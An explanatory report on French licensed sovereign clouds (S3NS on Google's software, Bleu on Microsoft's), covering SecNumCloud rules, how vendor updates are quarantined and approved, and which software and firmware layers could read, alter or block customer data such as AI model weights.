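# Vendor software updates and control planes as a path into partner-run sovereign clouds

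## Who supplies and who runs a licensed sovereign cloud

A licensed sovereign cloud is a cloud service that a local company runs on a foreign vendor's software. The local company controls the data centres, employs the staff and signs customer contracts. The vendor writes the software, licenses it to the local company and keeps sending new versions. France has two such services: S3NS, which runs Google's software, and Bleu, which runs Microsoft's.

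Public bodies and companies with sensitive data buy these services to get the functions of a large American cloud without placing the data under American law. US statutes such as the CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require a provider within US jurisdiction to give customers' data to the authorities. In Capgemini's *From policy to platform*, Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, estimates that American providers hold around 70% of the European cloud market.

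Under local control, the vendor's staff no longer work in the data centre, but the cloud still runs the vendor's code and keeps receiving new versions of it. Some of that code runs underneath customers' programs, with more authority over the machine than those programs have. The data centre may also send measurements and error reports to the vendor. The open question is whether these updates and reports let anyone read, alter or block what customers keep in the cloud.

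Four parties have a stake in who supplies and who runs a licensed sovereign cloud. The licensor, Google or Microsoft, is the US company that writes the cloud software. The operator, S3NS or Bleu, is the local company that controls and runs the installation. A customer is an organisation whose data or programs run there. The weights owner is a company that has trained an AI model and wants to keep others from copying it. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without paying for the training. An insurer that trains a model on its own claims records and runs it on S3NS is both a customer and a weights owner. If an AI developer lets the operator offer its model to that insurer, the developer owns the weights without being the customer, and it also has to worry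 that the operator's administrators might copy them.

### S3NS and Bleu

Thales, the French defence and electronics group, began a partnership with Google Cloud in October 2021 and created S3NS in 2022. S3NS sells a cloud called PREMI3NS. It has nearly 200 employees in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Only these employees operate the service, which runs in French data centres, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. PREMI3NS offers more than twenty services, including virtual machines, file storage, databases and BigQuery, Google's system for analysing very large tables. About thirty organisations tried it before its qualification. The insurers MGEN and Matmut, the finance company Qonto and Club Med are among those now moving systems onto it, and Thales uses it for its own engineering.

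PREMI3NS is built on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of Google's cloud that a partner runs as a separate installation. Google Cloud describes it as physically and logically isolated from the public Google cloud, and also offers it in preview in Germany. Thales announced the German service on 21 May 2026, in a statement published by Aviation & Defence Universe (2026). A new German company, wholly owned by Thales, is to run it with the same technology and operating model as S3NS, and Thales aimed for general availability by the end of 2026. Thales also presents the two regions as backups for each other, which helps less against a faulty or malicious update than against a fire or power failure, since both regions depend on the same licensor's code.

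Capgemini, the French IT services group, and Orange, the telecoms company, each own half of Bleu. The European Commission approved the venture in 2023, according to Orange, and the company was formed in January 2024. Orange Business' *Cloud de confiance*, an undated white paper, describes two data centres in France, with more to follow, in regions separate from Microsoft's own Azure regions. Bleu's staff run the service around the clock from two operations centres, one in the Paris area and one near Rennes. They handle the hardware, network, security monitoring and customer support. Bleu sells Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Microsoft 365, its suite of office, mail and meeting software. It reached general availability in October 2026 with several dozen services, and *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported that about a hundred should be available by the end of the year.

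Coumaros names EDF, Dassault Aviation, Crédit Mutuel and Orange itself as Bleu's customers, and says none of them uses Bleu for everything. EDF, the French electricity company, chose both Bleu and S3NS, and keeps nearly 80% of its data in its own private cloud. Bleu's licence agreement with Microsoft allows it to serve the European subsidiaries of its French clients. Coumaros refuses customers outside the EU because doing business in the United States could bring Bleu under the laws it exists to avoid.

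Thales and Google have published far more about how S3NS's cloud works internally than Bleu's shareholders have about Bleu's. Much of what follows is therefore based on S3NS, and Bleu may have made different technical choices.

### The SecNumCloud qualification

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, grants to individual cloud services. Coumaros says that French law requires public administrations to keep their sensitive data on a qualified service. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out version 3.2 of the rules, which covers staff vetting, access rights, encryption, physical security, incident handling and supplier relations. The main addition in this version is a set of criteria for protection from non-European law.

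Under those criteria, no single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the operator's capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. The rules also bar non-EU suppliers from technical access to customers' data. This restriction matters more for a licensed cloud, because a licensor can have its code installed without owning shares in the operator.

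Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* applies the ownership limits to Google and calls S3NS a joint venture of Google and Thales. Thales has used the same term, but its press release describes S3NS as "entirely controlled by Thales". An earlier written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, noted that the partners had announced a joint company but Thales was then the sole shareholder. Thales could have full control even if Google held a small stake, but it does not give a figure for one. The uncertainty matters little for the security of hosted data, because Google's possible influence comes through the licence and the code and would be much the same whether Google owned 0% or 24%.

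ANSSI qualified S3NS on 17 December 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), valid for three years, names the provider by its legal name, Thales Cloud Sécurisé. It attests that the service meets the SecNumCloud rules and "offers protection" (in French, "offre une protection") with regard to non-European law. Thales adds that audits take place every year and a full review every three. LSTI, one of the assessment centres that do the checking, explains in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* that ANSSI has now published the evaluation framework all the centres must use, and that it requires more audit time than LSTI's earlier method. The rules and the decision are public, but the decision refers to the assessment reports without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot learn from it how the assessors tested Google's software or whether they examined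 any particular update.

Bleu's status is harder to establish, and its qualification is best taken as unconfirmed. The Orange Business white paper describes the qualification as in progress, and ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* gave the first half of 2026 as the expected date. Coumaros calls Bleu an ANSSI-certified environment but cites no decision or date. ANSSI's *Catalogue produits et services qualifiés agréés certifiés* (2025) dates from June 2025, too early to settle the matter. General availability is not evidence of qualification either, because an operator can sell a service without ANSSI's approval.

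### The software stack

A cloud consists of layers of software, each relying on the one below. The table shows the usual division of work in a licensed cloud.

| Layer | What it does | Who writes it | Who installs and runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts and controls processors, graphics chips, network cards and server management chips | Makers of the components and servers, and the licensor where it designs its own | Operator |
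| Host system | Runs on each physical machine and divides it into virtual machines | Licensor, often with open-source parts | Operator |
| Control plane | Creates machines, grants permissions, issues keys and schedules work | Licensor | Operator |
| Managed services | Provide ready-made databases, storage, analytics or office software | Mostly the licensor | Operator |
| Customer's programs | Do the customer's own work | Customer or its suppliers | Customer |

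ANSSI's rules define four types of cloud service, which differ in how much of the stack the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare computing capacity and chooses its own operating system, programs and some network settings. With containers as a service, the operator also supplies the operating system, and the customer brings programs packaged with the libraries they need. With platform as a service, the customer controls only its applications and perhaps some settings. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application and controls little more than its business settings.

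Each step up puts more of the licensor's code between the customer and its data. ANSSI's decision on S3NS covers the first three cases but not the fourth, software as a service, which includes the Microsoft 365 service that Bleu sells. With software as a service, the licensor's software handles the customer's mail and documents, whereas a customer that rents only a virtual machine can choose every program that opens its files.

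ANSSI's four definitions divide the work between the provider and the customer, and the provider is always responsible for the infrastructure's administrators. A licensor that writes most of the layers but administers none of them fits neither role, which is why the companies' own accounts of who does what matter so much.

Google Cloud and S3NS seem to differ on how S3NS gets its software. Google Cloud says that the local partner has exclusive control of security-critical systems, identity management and authentication, and that local operators "build all components directly from source". A build turns source code, which programmers write, into a binary, which a machine executes. An operator that does its own builds knows that the binary matches the source it received. Yet Victor Vuillard, the technical and security director of S3NS, describes a procedure in which staff open and analyse each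 binary that Google sends, in a quarantine environment without customer data. Both accounts can be true if S3NS builds only the security-critical systems and receives the rest as binaries. This is the likelier reading, because Google makes its claim under the heading of security-critical systems, but neither company lists which components S3NS builds itself.

Orange Business and Capgemini describe the division of work at Bleu only in outline, with Microsoft supplying the technology and Bleu's teams operating it. Coumaros adds that SecNumCloud demands full visibility of the data passing in both directions between Microsoft and Bleu, so the design includes a two-way channel.

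Software usually crosses such a boundary as signed code. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, a machine computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one bit has changed. A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that the file is unchanged, but not that the code is harmless or that the right person held the key. Every chain of such checks ends in a root of trust, a key or chip that the machine accepts without further proof. Google Cloud says that the local partner controls all the cryptographic roots of trust in Google Cloud Dedicated. If so, S3NS decides whose signatures its machines accept.

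Telemetry consists of the measurements, logs and error reports that software sends to its operator or its maker. ANSSI's rules separate supervision, which collects measurements and alarms but cannot act on a system, from administration, which can change it. Telemetry belongs with supervision because it gives its recipient no way to change the system. However, a carelessly designed error report can contain some of the data that the program was handling when it failed.

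### Reading, altering and blocking

"Access to data" can mean the ability to read it, alter it or block its owner from using it, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another. Someone who can read data can copy a patient file or a set of model weights, and the owner may never notice because the original stays in place. Someone who can alter data can change a bank balance, add a name to a list of authorised users or modify weights so that a model behaves differently. Someone who can block access can keep the owner from its own data or programs, for instance by shutting down machines, refusing logins or destroying a decryption key. ANSSI defines security as availability, integrity and confidentiality, which correspond to protection against blocking, alteration and reading.

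Someone often has one of these powers without the others. For example, an administrator who cannot decrypt a disk can still erase it, while the recipient of a leaked log can read a secret but change nothing. Coumaros treats blocking as a separate danger, the "kill switch", and says that clients began worrying about it more recently than about foreign disclosure orders. Some banks are content with an American cloud for daily work and approach Bleu only for a fallback in case that cloud stops serving them. Bleu can provide that fallback as long as its own supply of Microsoft software continues.

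The licensor might use these powers through the software it writes. Its programmers decide what the control plane does, and an instruction hidden in an update would run with whatever authority the updated component has. This would not require administrator accounts in the production system or staff on site, and the licensor has neither if the companies' descriptions are right. It might misuse its position of its own accord, under a government order, or through a rogue employee.

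Unlike the supplier, the operator writes little of the code, but it has the buildings, the machines and the administrator accounts, and it decides what to install. It therefore has the most direct access to customers' data, and the qualification addresses that risk by regulating its staff and procedures. Customers who ask only about American involvement can overlook this risk, but an owner of model weights has to consider it, because an operator's employee with a copy of the weights could do as much damage as a foreign agency.

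An outside attacker starts with no control over the software's code and no account on the cloud. It can break into the licensor's build systems or steal a signing key, then send its own code through the update route under the licensor's name. It can also take over an operator's administrator account, or exploit a flaw in the software that neither company has noticed. In that last case, a delay in installing the licensor's next update helps the attacker.

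## How a vendor update enters S3NS and Bleu

Google's updates reach S3NS every day, as Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He said any complex cloud needs regular updates because the provider maintains both its own infrastructure and a large catalogue of operating systems, databases and other programs that customers can start on demand.

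A new software version from Google stops at a gateway and then goes into quarantine. If S3NS approves it, the version enters production and reaches S3NS's customers. Outsiders can learn about this route from ANSSI's rules, the two companies' accounts and Strubel's testimony.

### The signature and the gateway

Google writes the new version and would normally sign it with its own key. In describing how updates reach S3NS, neither company says which key S3NS checks.

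Google Cloud says that the local partner controls every cryptographic root of trust, and two arrangements would fit that statement. S3NS could set its machines to accept Google's signature, or it could re-sign each approved file with its own key and set the machines to accept only that signature. The choice matters if someone bypasses quarantine and gets a file into the production network. Under the first arrangement, the machines would load the file if it was signed with Google's key. Under the second, they would reject it unless it was signed with S3NS's key, so an attacker who had stolen Google's key would still need to steal S3NS's key in France.

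Google calls the gateway between itself and S3NS the Boundary Proxy. A proxy receives traffic on behalf of another system, so the two sides never connect directly. According to Google Cloud, the partner has to review and approve whatever enters through the gateway, which prevents anyone from deploying an unauthorised update. Vuillard, S3NS's technical director, does not mention the proxy by name, but he tells Thales that S3NS intercepts each update Google releases and redirects it to the quarantine environment. This is presumably what the proxy does with inbound software.

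Google lists the Boundary Proxy as a feature of its own product, so Google probably wrote it. In that case, the proxy that stops Google's updates also needs updates from Google. S3NS would have to examine each new version of the proxy at least as carefully as anything else that arrives, because a flaw in it could let later files through unexamined.

Requirement 12.10.c of ANSSI's rules obliges the operator to be able to inspect whatever comes in for the technical infrastructure and to remove it if necessary. ANSSI's examples are checks that an update is authentic and harmless and that any tools the supplier provides are harmless. A footnote defines incoming material as everything an installation needs, including the installation tools. The operator must process this material on special equipment that it runs and maintains itself, in a zone partitioned from the rest of the infrastructure.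 The inspection system must also keep activity logs, and its code must be open to audit.

The operator does not have to write the inspection system, so a proxy from Google can satisfy the rule. The main protection is then the audit condition, which prevents Google from withholding the proxy's code from an auditor. ANSSI may well have had licensed clouds in mind when it revised requirement 12.10 in version 3.2, which also added the criteria on non-European law.

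The requirement specifies where inspection happens and who runs it, but lets the operator decide how thorough it is. It does not set a minimum inspection time, list tests, or require a person to look at each file. An operator that only checked signatures and ran a virus scanner could argue that it had complied. S3NS describes a much more thorough inspection.

### The quarantine at S3NS

Thales says that all new technologies and updates to existing ones go through the quarantine environment. ANSSI requires physical separation between production and all other environments, so a harmful update that ran in quarantine should have no direct path to customers' files.

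According to Thales, Vuillard describes a three-part analysis. S3NS uses automated reverse engineering to work out what each binary (a compiled program file) does. It checks the result against a series of security criteria, then runs the new version and observes how its behaviour differs from that of the previous one. If, for example, the old version of a storage program contacted three other systems and the new version contacts a fourth, the comparison should reveal the extra connection, and S3NS can ask Google what it is for.

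Vuillard does not list the security criteria. Keeping them private is reasonable, because an attacker who knew them could write code to satisfy them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict they are.

Strubel's testimony to the Assemblée nationale inquiry supports the outline. He said that French teams can inspect, test and verify each update, have access to the source code and analyse updates systematically. His agency qualified S3NS, so he is better informed than any other outsider who has spoken publicly, but he also has an interest in defending the qualification. He conceded that examining code does not reveal every vulnerability. He also found it somewhat ironic that Google's updates at S3NS get much closer scrutiny than Microsoft's updates on the ordinary computers of French administrations and companies, which install them almost automatically.

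The volume of updates limits how much people can review. Thales gives an average of five million updated system components a year, or about 13,700 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, a year's updates would take more than 800,000 hours, the full-time work of about 520 people on French working hours. S3NS has nearly 200 employees in total, including those who run the cloud.

Software must therefore clear almost all of the components, and people can closely review only those it flags. If it flagged one component in a thousand, reviewers would have about 14 a day, which a small team could study properly. If it flagged one in a hundred, they would have 137 a day and would be under pressure to approve most of them without studying them properly. Either way, the staff who write the criteria have more influence over what enters production than the staff who review individual files.

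These estimates depend on what counts as a component, which Thales does not define. When S3NS installs one new program on a thousand servers, the count might go up by one or by a thousand. If S3NS had a thousand identical servers, five million installations a year could come from only 5,000 different updates, or about 14 a day, few enough for people to look at every one. S3NS's reliance on automated tools suggests that the real number of updates is well above 14 a day, but 13,700 is best read as an upper limit on the daily number of distinct files.

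### Source code and binaries

S3NS may compile only the security-critical systems, which would explain why Google says local operators build components from source while Vuillard describes opening each binary. Google Cloud also says the partner combines the logs of the security-critical systems with those of Google's dedicated cloud, which supports this reading. Google seems to treat these as two sets of systems, with the partner in fuller control of one.

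On that reading, S3NS compiles the software that establishes who a user is and which signatures the machines accept. Most of the rest would arrive from Google as binaries, probably including storage, databases and BigQuery. Google Cloud does not say which group the host system belongs to, although the host system runs underneath customers' programs and an operator would have good reason to build it locally.

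S3NS can also read source code that it does not compile. Thales says S3NS has access to Google's source code, which makes it easier to audit all the software and hardware layers. Cyrielle Chatelain, the parliamentary inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel whether the aim of source code access was to be able to rebuild the software. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he spoke of access and analysis but did not mention rebuilding.

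Another possible explanation is that S3NS compiles everything and opens Google's binaries only as a cross-check, but Vuillard describes comparing a new version with the previous one, which S3NS would need to do even if it never compiled anything. A cross-check would instead compare S3NS's own file with Google's. If the build were reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source code always yields the same file, bit for bit, any difference would show that the two files had not come from the same source and process.

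An attacker who breaks into Google's build machines could insert hostile code into a compiled component without changing its source. That code never reaches France if S3NS compiles the component itself. But if the component arrives compiled, S3NS's auditors could read the source and find nothing wrong, leaving the quarantine as the last chance to catch the code before production. Local compilation does not protect against hostile code in the source itself.

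### Approval, installation and rollback

S3NS decides whether to let an update into the customer environment, and Vuillard says it makes that decision only after the tests. Customers have no say in this, but ANSSI requires the operator to warn them as early as possible of work that may affect security or availability. The warning must give the planned start and end, the nature of the work, its likely effects and a contact person. For platform services, the operator must also announce changes to its software if it cannot guarantee full compatibility with what customers have built.

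Requirement 14.2 sets the conditions for approval. The operator must have a documented procedure for controlling changes and validate each change in a pre-production environment before it goes live. It must also keep a history of all the software versions it has used, whether it developed or bought them. The history must be complete enough to reconstruct an entire environment as it stood on a given date, and the operator must keep it as long as it keeps its backups.

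Pre-production validation tests whether the system still works with an update installed, whereas the inspection in 12.10.c checks whether the file is authentic and harmless. A legitimate update can fail the pre-production test by breaking a database, and a malicious one can easily pass it. Vuillard mentions only the quarantine and production environments, so S3NS may run both checks in quarantine. His comparison of old and new behaviour would be useful for both.

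Once S3NS has approved an update, its own staff install it. Google Cloud says that local operators manage deployment into production. In the abstract of a conference talk, Ruget, who works on security architecture at S3NS, explains that each administrator's terminal runs from a fixed system image and verifies its integrity during startup and afterwards. When an administrator connects to production, a security chip in the terminal sends a signed report of the software the terminal has loaded, a procedure called attestation. A production system can then refuse a terminal with altered software, even if the administrator's credentials are valid. S3NS has said what kind of key is involved at only a few points on the route, including this one. The check protects against tampered terminals, but an administrator can still install a bad update from a sound one.

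Large cloud companies usually install a new version on a few machines first, then on more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults that testing has missed. As an example of what can happen otherwise, Strubel reminded the Assemblée nationale inquiry that a faulty update to the market's dominant security product paralysed millions of computers around the world shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris. Requirement 14.2 does not include staged installation, and Vuillard's account ends with the decision to install. S3NS may well install updates in stages, since Google's own software teams routinely do, but it has not described how.

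The operator can use the version history to return to an earlier version after a failure. However, ANSSI describes the history as a way to reconstruct a past environment, in a test environment if necessary, which is more useful for investigating a fault than for repairing one within minutes. A separate rule requires the operator to back up its software and configurations every day and to test regularly that it can restore them. Neither rule sets a time limit for undoing an update. Returning to an old version is also risky, because the old version may be unable to read data that the new one has already converted, and it brings back any security hole that the update had closed.

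### New services

A new service takes a longer route to S3NS's customers than an update to an existing one. Patience (2026) describes the steps in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, an analyst's report on an S3NS summit in Paris. Google delivers the service to S3NS's infrastructure in a phase called "turnup". S3NS then trains its staff and assesses the service's security, ANSSI qualifies the service, and S3NS releases it to customers. New services arrive every quarter, following an 18-month plan that S3NS revises every six months to match Google's product planning.

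This gives ANSSI a say before any customer can use a new service. For routine updates, the companies describe only S3NS's own decision, and ANSSI would see the results at the annual audit. Daily approval by the agency would hardly be practical. A service can therefore change considerably, one small update at a time, after ANSSI has examined it. The rules include a section on reviewing major changes, but whether that review applies depends on when a series of small changes counts as a major one.

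S3NS's chief executive, Cyprien Falque, said at the summit that general release used to take about six months after Google's delivery and that the company now expected it to take about one. Patience attributes the change to a more flexible qualification procedure that S3NS agreed with ANSSI. The shorter wait narrows the gap between S3NS's catalogue and Google's, but it also leaves less time to study code that S3NS has never run before. Because S3NS has no earlier version to compare with that code, one of Vuillard's three quarantine tests is of little use for a service's first release.

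### Emergency fixes and configuration changes

Some updates need to be installed quickly. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that about 50,000 software vulnerabilities become public each year and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. While a fix from Google for one of these is in quarantine, attackers can still exploit the vulnerability.

ANSSI's requirement 14.2 contains no exception for urgent corrections. Another rule requires the operator to watch for new vulnerabilities, assess its exposure and take suitable measures, but does not explicitly allow it to skip validation. Under a literal reading, an emergency fix goes through the same validation as any other update, only faster. Automated analysis makes this feasible because it can test one urgent file ahead of thousands of ordinary ones. S3NS can also limit its exposure in the meantime without installing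 new code, for instance by switching off the vulnerable function or blocking the network traffic that would exploit it.

The public accounts leave out who at S3NS can declare an emergency and which tests staff may then shorten. An attacker who controlled Google's release process would have good reason to label a hostile update as urgent, so a lenient emergency procedure would weaken the ordinary one. A cautious operator would install the fix after a shorter analysis, then complete the full analysis and keep the old version ready to restore if it revealed a problem.

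Configuration changes raise a different problem, because they can alter a program's behaviour without changing the program itself. A configuration is a set of values that a program reads while it runs, such as a list of permitted users, an address to contact or a switch that turns a function on. A change of this kind caused the 2024 failure that Strubel mentioned. The American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new file of detection data, and the program already on their machines crashed when it read the file.

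Configuration files from Google should also stop at the gateway, since Google Cloud applies partner approval to all "payloads", not just programs. ANSSI's definition of incoming material is open-ended enough to include them. The quarantine is less obviously suited to checking them, because reverse engineering applies to compiled code, and a configuration file may be a few lines of readable text whose effect depends entirely on the program that reads it. To judge that effect, S3NS has to run the file with the program.

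Suppose Google ships a program with a new function switched off. The program behaves just like its predecessor and passes quarantine. A month later, a one-line configuration file switches the function on. If S3NS tests only this file for obvious faults, the function enters service without anyone having observed it. Testing the program in quarantine with the new setting would close this gap.

S3NS's own administrators also change settings. These changes never cross the boundary with Google, so the Boundary Proxy and requirement 12.10.c don't control them. They fall under requirement 14.2, which covers changes to the information system wherever they originate. When one administrator can change a setting in seconds, the protection depends on whether the system forces that person to follow the change procedure.

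### Microsoft's updates at Bleu and Delos

According to Orange Business, Bleu's own teams run the service, so they presumably decide whether to install a Microsoft update. Coumaros, Bleu's chief executive, attributes two-way visibility to SecNumCloud, and the inbound half matches requirement 12.10.c. This does not establish whether Bleu's staff can read Microsoft's source code, whether they compile any of it, or whether they open binaries as S3NS does.

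Strubel's testimony does not explain how Bleu handles updates. Chatelain asked about Franco-American partnerships in general and mentioned Microsoft's Windows teams, but the answer in the Assemblée nationale record is about S3NS, then the only such partnership with a SecNumCloud qualification, so Bleu was still unqualified on 30 April 2026. Once ANSSI qualifies Bleu, customers can count on a separate inspection zone under Bleu's control, with logs and auditable code, and on pre-production validation and a version history. They cannot infer from the qualification alone how deeply Bleu examines each update or whose signature its machines accept.

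Some updates are also harder for Bleu to judge because its catalogue includes Microsoft 365, where customers protect their mail and documents largely through settings. Orange Business counts more than 200 security recommendations, involving over a thousand parameters, for a single customer's Microsoft 365 environment. A new version that changed one default value could expose documents even if every file in the update was authentic and free of hostile code. ANSSI's rule on warning customers would apply, but Bleu can only warn them about changes it has noticed.

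Orange Business says Bleu eventually wants to offer all of Azure and Microsoft 365. Each added service means more work, because it brings in code that Bleu has not run in production before, followed by continuing updates to that code.

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is the German public sector's counterpart to Bleu and also relies on Microsoft's software. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Germany has not chosen a demanding certification like SecNumCloud, and Chatelain described the German approach as a scale with several levels of control. The French requirements 12.10.c and 14.2 do not bind Delos, so any duty to quarantine Microsoft's updates would have to come from German rules, its contracts or its own policy.

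## What control-plane software and firmware can reach once installed

Once an approved update is running at S3NS, monitoring may catch it misbehaving, but often only after it has read or changed something. Code that runs beneath a customer's virtual machine can usually read whatever that machine reads, because the lower layer allocates the machine's memory and disks.

ANSSI warns customers in its SecNumCloud rules that the rules offer no strong technical guarantee against the operator accessing data while the service processes it, only contractual commitments. It advises customers who want technical protection to add encryption under their own control. The warning is about the operator, but the licensor's code runs at the same level of the system.

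Google Cloud's *Google Infrastructure Security Design Overview* (2024) describes the layers in Google's own data centres. S3NS probably has similar components, and Microsoft's cloud has counterparts to all of them.

### The hypervisor

The hypervisor is the part of the host system that divides a physical server into virtual machines. It assigns memory to each one and can normally read all of it. A hostile version could copy passwords, documents or encryption keys from a running machine and leave no trace inside it. It could also change data in memory or pause the machine indefinitely. The customer's security software would be unlikely to detect this, because it runs inside the virtual machine and depends on the hypervisor for everything it observes.

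An unintentional flaw in a hypervisor is dangerous too. Several customers often share a server, and a flaw could let a program in one virtual machine read the memory of another. ANSSI reminds customers that virtualisation is not equivalent to physical separation, and requires the operator to include a failure of the barriers between customers in its risk assessment. On its public cloud, Google also rents whole servers to single customers, which keeps other customers' virtual machines off the server but leaves the hypervisor in place.

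### Identity and keys

In Google's design, a central identity service verifies the credentials of a user or program and issues a short-lived ticket that other services accept as proof of identity. The cloud then checks whether the user or program has permission for the request before passing it to a service such as a database.

A hostile version of the identity service could expose customer data even if it holds no customer files. It could issue a ticket in a customer's name to someone else, who could then read and alter whatever the customer can, and the activity would appear in the logs as the customer's own. It could also lock the customer out by not issuing tickets. Google can centrally revoke servers' identities after a security incident, and a false revocation would cut healthy servers off from the production network. The local control of identity management that Google Cloud describes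 determines who administers the service and probably who compiles it, but the code is still Google's.

The key-management service stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. By default, Google's public cloud encrypts stored data with keys that Google owns and manages. Customers can instead create their own keys in Cloud KMS, Google's key-management service, and set the rules for their use, but Google's software still enforces those rules. Google says that only authorised local personnel handle keys in Google Cloud Dedicated.

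A hostile key service could decrypt data for someone the customer had never authorised. That person would also need the encrypted file, either through a second faulty or hostile component or from a stolen copy. Storing keys in a tamper-resistant chip makes them hard to copy, but a hostile service could still send the chip decryption requests. Blocking the customer's access is easier than reading the data, since destroying the only key to a file makes the file useless. Google normally waits before deleting a key so that a mistake can be reversed, but hostile code in the service could skip the waiting period. ANSSI's rules suggest at least one key per customer, which limits how much data a single leaked key exposes.

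A customer can also keep its key on its own equipment outside the cloud and release it only to programs it recognises. This protection depends on how the customer's key server verifies a program's identity. If the server accepts the cloud's identity tickets, a hostile identity service could impersonate a recognised program and obtain the key.

### Storage and scheduling

Google's storage system encrypts data before writing it to disk, which protects against stolen disks and malicious disk firmware. But the storage software may handle the data before that encryption, and a hostile version could copy it then. If the customer encrypts a file before uploading it, the storage service never has a readable copy. The service could still delete the file or return an old version. Good encryption software detects a damaged file, but it accepts an old one as genuine unless the customer has recorded elsewhere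 which version is current.

Encrypting everything beforehand is impractical for many services. A database has to read the values it adds up, and Bleu's Microsoft 365 service generally has to open messages to search them.

The scheduler decides which server runs each program. Google's scheduler, Borg, can run the same program on thousands of machines. A scheduler does not need to open customers' files, but a hostile version could move a customer's virtual machine to a server with a tampered hypervisor or start a program with different settings. Above all, it could block access by stopping programs across the whole cloud. An ordinary fault could do the same, so the operator has to test the scheduler for reliability as carefully as for hostile code.

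Google's design does not assume that services can trust one another. The owner of each service can list which others may call it, and a security policy can require a second engineer to approve a sensitive operation. These limits help contain a single faulty or hijacked service, but they would be less effective against a hostile licensor, which could change several services over a few weeks of updates. Before Google's servers receive credentials for the production network, they must also pass a check that they are running the intended software and firmware. A harmful update that S3NS had approved by mistake would pass this check, because the approval would have made it the intended software.

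### A model's weights from disk to graphics memory

Suppose an insurer has trained a model with 70 billion weights on its claims records. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes. The insurer encrypts the file at its head office, uploads it to S3NS and keeps the key on its own equipment. It then rents a virtual machine with several graphics chips to run the model.

| Stage | Are the weights readable? | Whose code is present |
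|---|---|---|
| File in storage | No | Licensor's storage software; disk maker's firmware |
| Transfer to the virtual machine | No | Licensor's storage, network and host software; network-card firmware |
| Decryption in the server's main memory | Yes, and so is the key | Insurer's program and operating system; licensor's hypervisor; processor and server makers' firmware |
| Copying to the graphics chips | Yes | The same, plus the graphics-chip maker's driver and firmware |
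| Graphics memory while the model runs | Yes | Graphics-chip maker's driver and firmware; licensor's hypervisor, which controls access to the chips |
| Graphics memory after shutdown | Yes, until something erases it | Graphics-chip firmware; licensor's hypervisor and scheduler |

Encryption protects the weights until the insurer's program starts. The program then requests the key from head office, decrypts the file in main memory and copies the weights to the graphics chips. To answer a question, the chips multiply the weights by numbers computed from that question. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a model of this size, so the weights stay readable in graphics memory as long as the model is in service, which may be months.

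A hostile hypervisor could copy the weights from main memory as the program loads them. It could also change a few weights after the program had checked the file, which would alter the model's answers but leave the stored file intact. The easiest target is the decryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. Someone who copied the key from memory and had the encrypted file from the storage service could decrypt the weights later on other machines, without moving 140 gigabytes out of a running server's memory.

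If the insurer became suspicious and withdrew its key, no program could open the stored file again. But the running program would still have the weights in memory, and copies already made would be unaffected. ANSSI's advice to add customer-controlled encryption is therefore sound for backups and archives, but it does not protect a running model. Confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory while it runs, is meant to provide that protection, and it relies on firmware.

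### Who signs the firmware

Firmware runs below or beside the hypervisor, and the component's maker usually signs it. The operator installs it but has little influence over its contents.

A processor's microcode is a small internal program that determines how it carries out instructions. Chip makers correct it after sale by issuing patches, which the server's startup firmware or operating system loads. On AMD processors, normally only microcode that AMD has signed will load, as TechSpot explains. An operator can therefore postpone a patch or choose between AMD's versions, but it cannot alter one and sign the result itself. Microcode is also very difficult to inspect because the makers do not publish the source code. Large software companies have the same difficulty. In its security notice *CVE-2024-36347*, Red Hat, the American supplier of a widely used Linux system, says it does not have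 enough insight into this kind of binary content, or control over it, to issue its own security advisory, and refers customers to the vendor.

The same is broadly true of graphics chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics chips for AI, signs the firmware for its data-centre products, and operators cannot replace it with their own. This firmware runs on the chip that holds the readable weights. Google Cloud says models on its dedicated service run on dedicated graphics chips, but it does not name the maker.

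Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server, install an operating system and update firmware remotely. The American company AMI writes the firmware for millions of these controllers, and server makers pass it on to their customers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) notes that this firmware runs outside the control of the server's operating system and has full access to system resources. Operators have more choice here than with processors, because open-source management firmware exists. On boards that accept it, an operator can read the code, compile it and sometimes sign it with its own key.

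Google may also be a firmware supplier to S3NS. It designs the server boards for its own data centres and fits them with Titan, a security chip that identifies the machine and serves as a hardware root of trust. S3NS has not said whether its servers contain Titan chips. If they do, Google's claim that the local partner controls every root of trust would be true only if the partner also controls the keys Titan relies on.

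Intel and AMD build a separate small processor into their main processors, and its firmware runs beneath the hypervisor. In a Techzine article, two specialists disagree about how much this matters. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures, argues that Intel's version can send traffic under the server's network address, so a firewall cannot distinguish it from the server's own traffic. Aurélien Francillon, a researcher at the French institute EURECOM, accepts that firmware backdoors are possible but thinks network isolation and monitoring keep nearly all attackers from using them. Goodacre expects that states would still get through these defenses.

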